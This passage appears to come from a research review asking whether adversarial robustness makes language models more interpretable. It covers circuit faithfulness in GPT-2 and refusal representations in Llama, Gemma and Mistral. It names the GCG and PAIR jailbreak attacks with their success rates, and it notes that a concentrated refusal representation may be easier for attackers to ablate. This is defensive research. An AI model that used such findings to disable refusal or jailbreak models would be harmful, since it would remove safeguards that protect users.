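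Here f_{i,t} is the feature's activation at position t, on either the normal prompt or a corrupted one with the names swapped. The formula multiplies the change in activation by the gradient, which gives a first-order estimate of the feature's effect. It took 343 features to account for 90% of the total attribution in the standard model and 276 in the robust model.

Those numbers are 21% and 23% of each model's active features, so attribution was no more concentrated in the robust model. The robust model needed fewer features because fewer were active.

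Having fewer features could make the robust model easier to inspect, but the count includes features that are active on only one prompt, and it may be lower because the robust model represents names in less detail. The two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also have separate dictionaries, and an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the features a model uses.

Elimadi also switched off the 100 features with the largest attributions, one at a time, and measured how much the model's full output distribution changed. On average, the robust model's features had smaller effects for two of the three SAE pairs and larger effects for the third. The typical feature had about the same effect in both models. There is no clear evidence that individual features in the robust model have more specialised roles.

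### The size of the circuit

Reverse-engineering a behaviour also requires knowing how components pass information to each other. Elimadi treated GPT-2 Small as a graph of 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks joined by 32,491 edges, each of which carries information from one part of the model to a later one. The method for finding a circuit had four steps:

1. Run the model on 200 prompts and on corrupted versions with the names swapped.
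2. Estimate from gradients how much the score depends on each edge, averaging over five points between the normal and corrupted inputs.
3. Keep the k edges with the largest estimates at their normal values, and give every other edge its value from the corrupted prompt.
4. Measure how much of the normal behaviour remains.

The measure in the last step is faithfulness:

$$F(k)=\frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k)-Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean})-Y(\text{corrupt})}$$

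For example, suppose the score is 4 on normal prompts and −4 when the names are swapped. A circuit with a score of 2.8 then has a faithfulness of 6.8/8 = 85%, but only 70% of the model's normal preference for the right name. A circuit with no preference between the names would have a faithfulness of 50%.

Elimadi tested 16 circuit sizes, which roughly doubled from one edge to the whole graph, and recorded the first size that reached each level of faithfulness. The table also includes a second pair of models, trained on another collection of web text called FineWeb:

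| Faithfulness required | Standard | Robust | Standard, FineWeb | Robust, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 512 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

In the main pair, the standard model needed fewer edges to reach 70% faithfulness, and the two models tied at 80% and 85%. The robust model needed a quarter as many edges as the standard model at 90% and an eighth as many at 95%. Elimadi regards anything below 85% as too unfaithful to count as a circuit. The result at 70% was reversed with FineWeb, so the standard model's advantage at that level seems unreliable. The robust model's advantage at high faithfulness appeared in both pairs.

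The ratios are less precise than they look because the tested sizes were far apart. A result of 1,000 edges means 512 were too few, and a result of 4,000 means 2,000 were too few. If faithfulness rises steadily between the tested sizes, the standard model's circuit at 90% could be from two to nearly eight times as large as the robust one's. At 95%, it could be from 4 to 16 times as large. Where the two models tie, their circuits could still differ in size by almost a factor of two.

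The faithfulness scores themselves show how much depends on the chosen level:

| Edges kept | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, the standard model's score rises by only 0.04, so a small change in the required level would greatly change the size of its circuit. The robust model's score reaches 0.97 at 2,000 edges but falls to 0.92 at 4,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as more edges were added, the robust model would need 8,000 edges instead of 2,000, and its advantage would shrink from eightfold to twofold.

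Elimadi also calculated the area under each faithfulness curve, which combines the results for all circuit sizes into one number. The standard model scored higher, at 0.87 compared with 0.60, out of a maximum of about 10.4. Circuit size is on a logarithmic scale, so going from one edge to two counts as much as going from 8,000 to 16,000. The standard model's lead comes entirely from subgraphs of fewer than 1,000 edges, and above that size the robust model has the larger area.

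Both areas are small because many of the smallest subgraphs have negative scores. With a single edge, both models score about −0.97, much worse than the fully corrupted model, although one edge would normally make little difference. Elimadi suggests that ranking edges by the absolute size of their effect includes edges that reduce support for the right answer. Ranking edges by signed effect might give different circuits for both models.

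The method's use of gradients to find edges may also be a problem. Robust training makes a model respond more smoothly to changes in its embeddings, so gradients may estimate the importance of edges more accurately in the robust model. The method could then find a smaller circuit in the robust model even if the smallest possible circuits in the two models were the same size. That would still help someone using the method, but it would not mean that the robust model's computation was simpler. Testing this would require measuring the effects of some edges directly in both models.

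Because models can compensate for a missing component, Elimadi also removed several components at once to find backups. The standard model again had the larger area under the curve. But the resulting circuits had only 10 to 14 heads and MLP blocks, and neither model's circuit came close to 85% faithfulness, so this check provides little evidence about the results at 90% and 95%.

Even the smaller circuits would be hard for a person to follow. A thousand edges is 3% of the graph, and 16,000 is about half. Li and Subramani also found that circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks, the same kind of components as Elimadi's, were often not specific to their task.

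### Replications and missing controls

The advantage at high faithfulness does not depend on which robust model is used. All six models that Elimadi trained adversarially on the first collection of text reached 90% faithfulness with 1,000 or 2,000 edges and 95% with 2,000. These six models include the two that failed the check for gradient masking.

But all six comparisons used the same standard model. If that model had an unusually large circuit, the adversarially trained models' circuits would look small in every comparison. The only other standard model, from the FineWeb pair, had a circuit half as large at 95%. Elimadi did not train several standard models to see how much their circuit sizes vary.

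The circuit results also come from one set of 200 prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues that a circuit is a statistical estimate that depends on the sampled inputs and the method's settings, and notes that researchers seldom report the estimate's uncertainty. Repeating the search on other sets of prompts would show whether findings such as the dip at 4,000 edges are real properties of the robust model.

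Elimadi's experiment did not include a model trained on random changes to the embeddings, so it cannot separate the effects of robustness from those of regularisation. At 95% faithfulness, the mildest adversarial training gave the same circuit size as the strongest. If training with random noise also gave that size, resistance to attacks would be an unlikely explanation for it. The result of such a test is hard to predict, because noise and adversarial training had opposite effects on the agreement between attention and gradients in Kitada and Iyatomi's text classifiers.

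Robust training also weakened another ability. In the Greater-Than task, the model reads that something lasted from, say, 1732 to 17-something and should predict a final two digits above 32. The score is the total probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones:

$$\text{PD}=\sum_{y>32}p(y)-\sum_{y\le 32}p(y)$$

The probability on valid endings minus the probability on invalid ones fell from 0.671 in the standard model to 0.442 in the robust one. If all the probability goes to two-digit endings, the share on valid ones fell from 84% to 72%. The released model scored 0.706, so the extra training alone caused only a small loss. All six adversarially trained models did worse than the standard model, and the most robust did worst.

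On this task, the robust model again had fewer active features than the standard model (360 compared with 563) and needed fewer edges to reach 95% faithfulness (2,000 compared with 8,000). Elimadi does not count this as independent support, because a model that performs a task less well may use fewer features and connections for that reason alone.

The study measured the size of circuits but did not test whether people understood the robust model better. One way to test this would be to give people circuits from both models and ask them to predict each model's answers to new prompts. Elimadi also did not examine whether the robust model's input gradients pointed towards sensible words, so the study does not show whether robust language models have readable gradients like those of robust image classifiers. Larger models may behave differently.

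### Refusal in Llama 2

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied a model more than 50 times as large. They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B, an open chat model from Meta: the original, one trained against attacks on its token embeddings, and one trained against attacks on its activations. The last method, latent adversarial training, splits the model into early layers f and later layers g and perturbs what passes between them:

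$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Abbas and colleagues perturbed the residual stream at the fourth layer. The hope is that activations represent more abstract properties than embeddings do, so one perturbation can stand in for many different attacks on the text.

They then paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones and recorded each model's activations at the last token in layer 14 of 32. Subtracting the activations for the harmless request from those for the harmful one gave 100 difference vectors per model. If these vectors all pointed the same way, one direction would describe them completely. Singular value decomposition measures how close they come to this by finding the direction that accounts for most of the differences, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. If σⱼ is the size of the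 j-th component, its share is

$$\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}$$

The shares were:

| Version | First component | Second component | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49.43% | 4.76% | 54.19% |
| Embedding-space training | 43.76% | 4.79% | 48.55% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 74% |

After latent adversarial training, the first two components accounted for about three quarters of the differences. Most of the increase came from the second component, whose share rose fourfold. Embedding-space training did not concentrate the differences, and it slightly lowered the first component's share. Where the perturbations are applied during training may therefore matter, although each result comes from a single model.

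The original model is an imperfect baseline because it did not receive the extra fine-tuning that both robust versions did. Comparing the two robust versions with each other avoids this problem and shows an even larger difference.

The components may represent something other than refusal, so latent adversarial training may not have given the model a simpler representation of refusal. One example pair contrasts a request for hacking code with a request for health tips, which differ in topic as well as in harmfulness. Abbas and colleagues say they are uncertain what the directions mean.

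The differences can also be concentrated without separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose one pair gives the difference (3, 0) and another gives (−3, 0). Both differences lie along a single direction, but the harmful request is further along it in one pair and the harmless request is further along it in the other. Plots of the activations suggested that latent adversarial training made the two kinds of request harder to tell apart.

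Abbas and colleagues report that the more concentrated representation was also easier to remove from the model, but the difference from the original model was small enough to be due to chance. If the effect is real, a representation that is easier for researchers to find may also be easier for an attacker to disable.

These results are hard to compare with those for GPT-2 because the studies measured different things. Elimadi found more compact activations after embedding-space training, whereas Llama 2's refusal representation was slightly more spread out after the same kind of training. Elimadi measured activations on ordinary text and features used in a grammatical task, while Abbas and colleagues measured differences between two kinds of request, and a model could become simpler in one respect but not the other.

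### Training without the refusal feature

Interpretability can also help researchers make a model robust. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) studied the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, which they call the refusal feature. Four quite different attacks tended to shift activations against this feature, making harmful requests look more like harmless ones. Restoring the feature to its usual value mostly stopped the attacks from working.

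They used this finding to replace the compute-intensive search for a worst-case perturbation. During training, the model had to refuse harmful requests while the refusal feature was sometimes missing from its activations. They recalculated the feature every four training steps because it changes as the model learns. On average, the method needed only 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning and no extra backward passes.

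The table shows how often two of the attacks succeeded before and after training. GCG searches for token swaps, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.1% → 13.3% | 29.9% → 11.5% | 65.9 → 65.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.5% → 16.6% | 69.7% → 21.8% | 58.9 → 58.2 |
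| Gemma-7B | 61.4% → 11.6% | 38.4% → 8.75% | 52.0 → 52.4 |

Training on the same requests without removing the feature helped much less. GCG still succeeded 28.3%, 57.5% and 54.7% of the time, so most of the improvement against it came from removing the feature, not from the extra examples of refusal.

Yu and colleagues did not test whether the trained models were easier to interpret. Their method might even make models harder to interpret, because it teaches a model not to depend on the feature researchers can find most easily. If the model then recognises harmful requests in several other ways, a description based on one direction will be less complete.

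In *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) applied refusal feature training to Llama-3.2-1B and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. The best probe identified harmful requests with 99.2% accuracy in the original model and 99.2 to 99.3% after the training. Harmfulness was therefore equally easy to detect in both, but accuracy in the original model left almost no room for improvement. Probes also detect only whether information is present, so these results don't show how the model uses it.

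The training raised this model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 7.8% to 23.8% or 21.2%, depending on the length of training. Yu and colleagues saw no such increase in Llama-3-8B, but they used different test requests and trained only small matrices added to the model, while Merchan and colleagues updated all of their model's weights.

Merchan and colleagues also tested training that pushes a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests closer together. This training seemed to spread refusal over more directions than in the original model when they examined some layers, but not when they examined others. This is a reason not to treat the number of directions as a fixed property of a model.

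Other work suggests that training data and the training objective, as well as robustness, affect how concentrated a model's representation of refusal is. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, linked concentrated refusal in a small OLMo model to repetitive wording at the start of the refusals in its training data. More varied openings spread the representation over more directions. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes safety training that deliberately produces several directions, each able to cause refusal. A robust model can therefore represent refusal in a concentrated or a distributed way.

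### The features behind refusal

Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed picture of refusal than one or two directions can. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) searched chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for features that affected refusal across seven categories of harm. Some features appeared in every category, while others were specific to certain ones.

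The features for specific harms and the shared refusal features seem to have different roles. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activation of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while suppressing random features reduced it by 5% and 19%. This suggests that the model first represents what is harmful about a request and then activates a more general refusal mechanism. A single direction that separates harmful from harmless requests would mix these two steps.

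The shared features also helped detect when refusal would fail. Yeo and colleagues trained classifiers on plainly worded requests, then tested whether the classifiers could tell plainly harmful requests from disguised ones that the model answered. A classifier that used only the refusal features was right 86% of the time in Gemma and 75% in Llama, compared with 68% and 51% for one that used the model's full activations.

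Models also refuse for different reasons. A request may be dangerous, or the model may lack information or be unable to do what the user wants. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 groups of requests. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but clearly different.

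Yet strengthening any of these directions had almost the same effect on how often a model refused, both for requests it should refuse and for ones it should answer. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. SAEs helped explain this by showing that the different kinds of refusal shared a core of features, to which each kind added more specialised ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that intervening on a single direction hides this structure.

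*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar mixture inside one refusal direction, which broke down into several features for tone and phrasing, such as politeness and apology. Only one of these features produced the opening word that made the model refuse. A direction can therefore look simple and control behaviour reliably while combining features with different roles.

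Abbas and colleagues used one collection of harmful requests to study Llama 2, so their two components may describe how those requests differ from ordinary instructions without capturing other kinds of refusal. The components could also combine many features, in which case their larger share of the variance would not mean there are fewer features to understand.

None of these SAE studies of refusal compares a standard model with an adversarially trained version. Such a comparison could count the shared and specialised features in each model and check whether the same features cause refusal in both. It would need a separate SAE for each model, because an SAE trained on the standard model might describe the robust model poorly and make its features look more tangled than they are.
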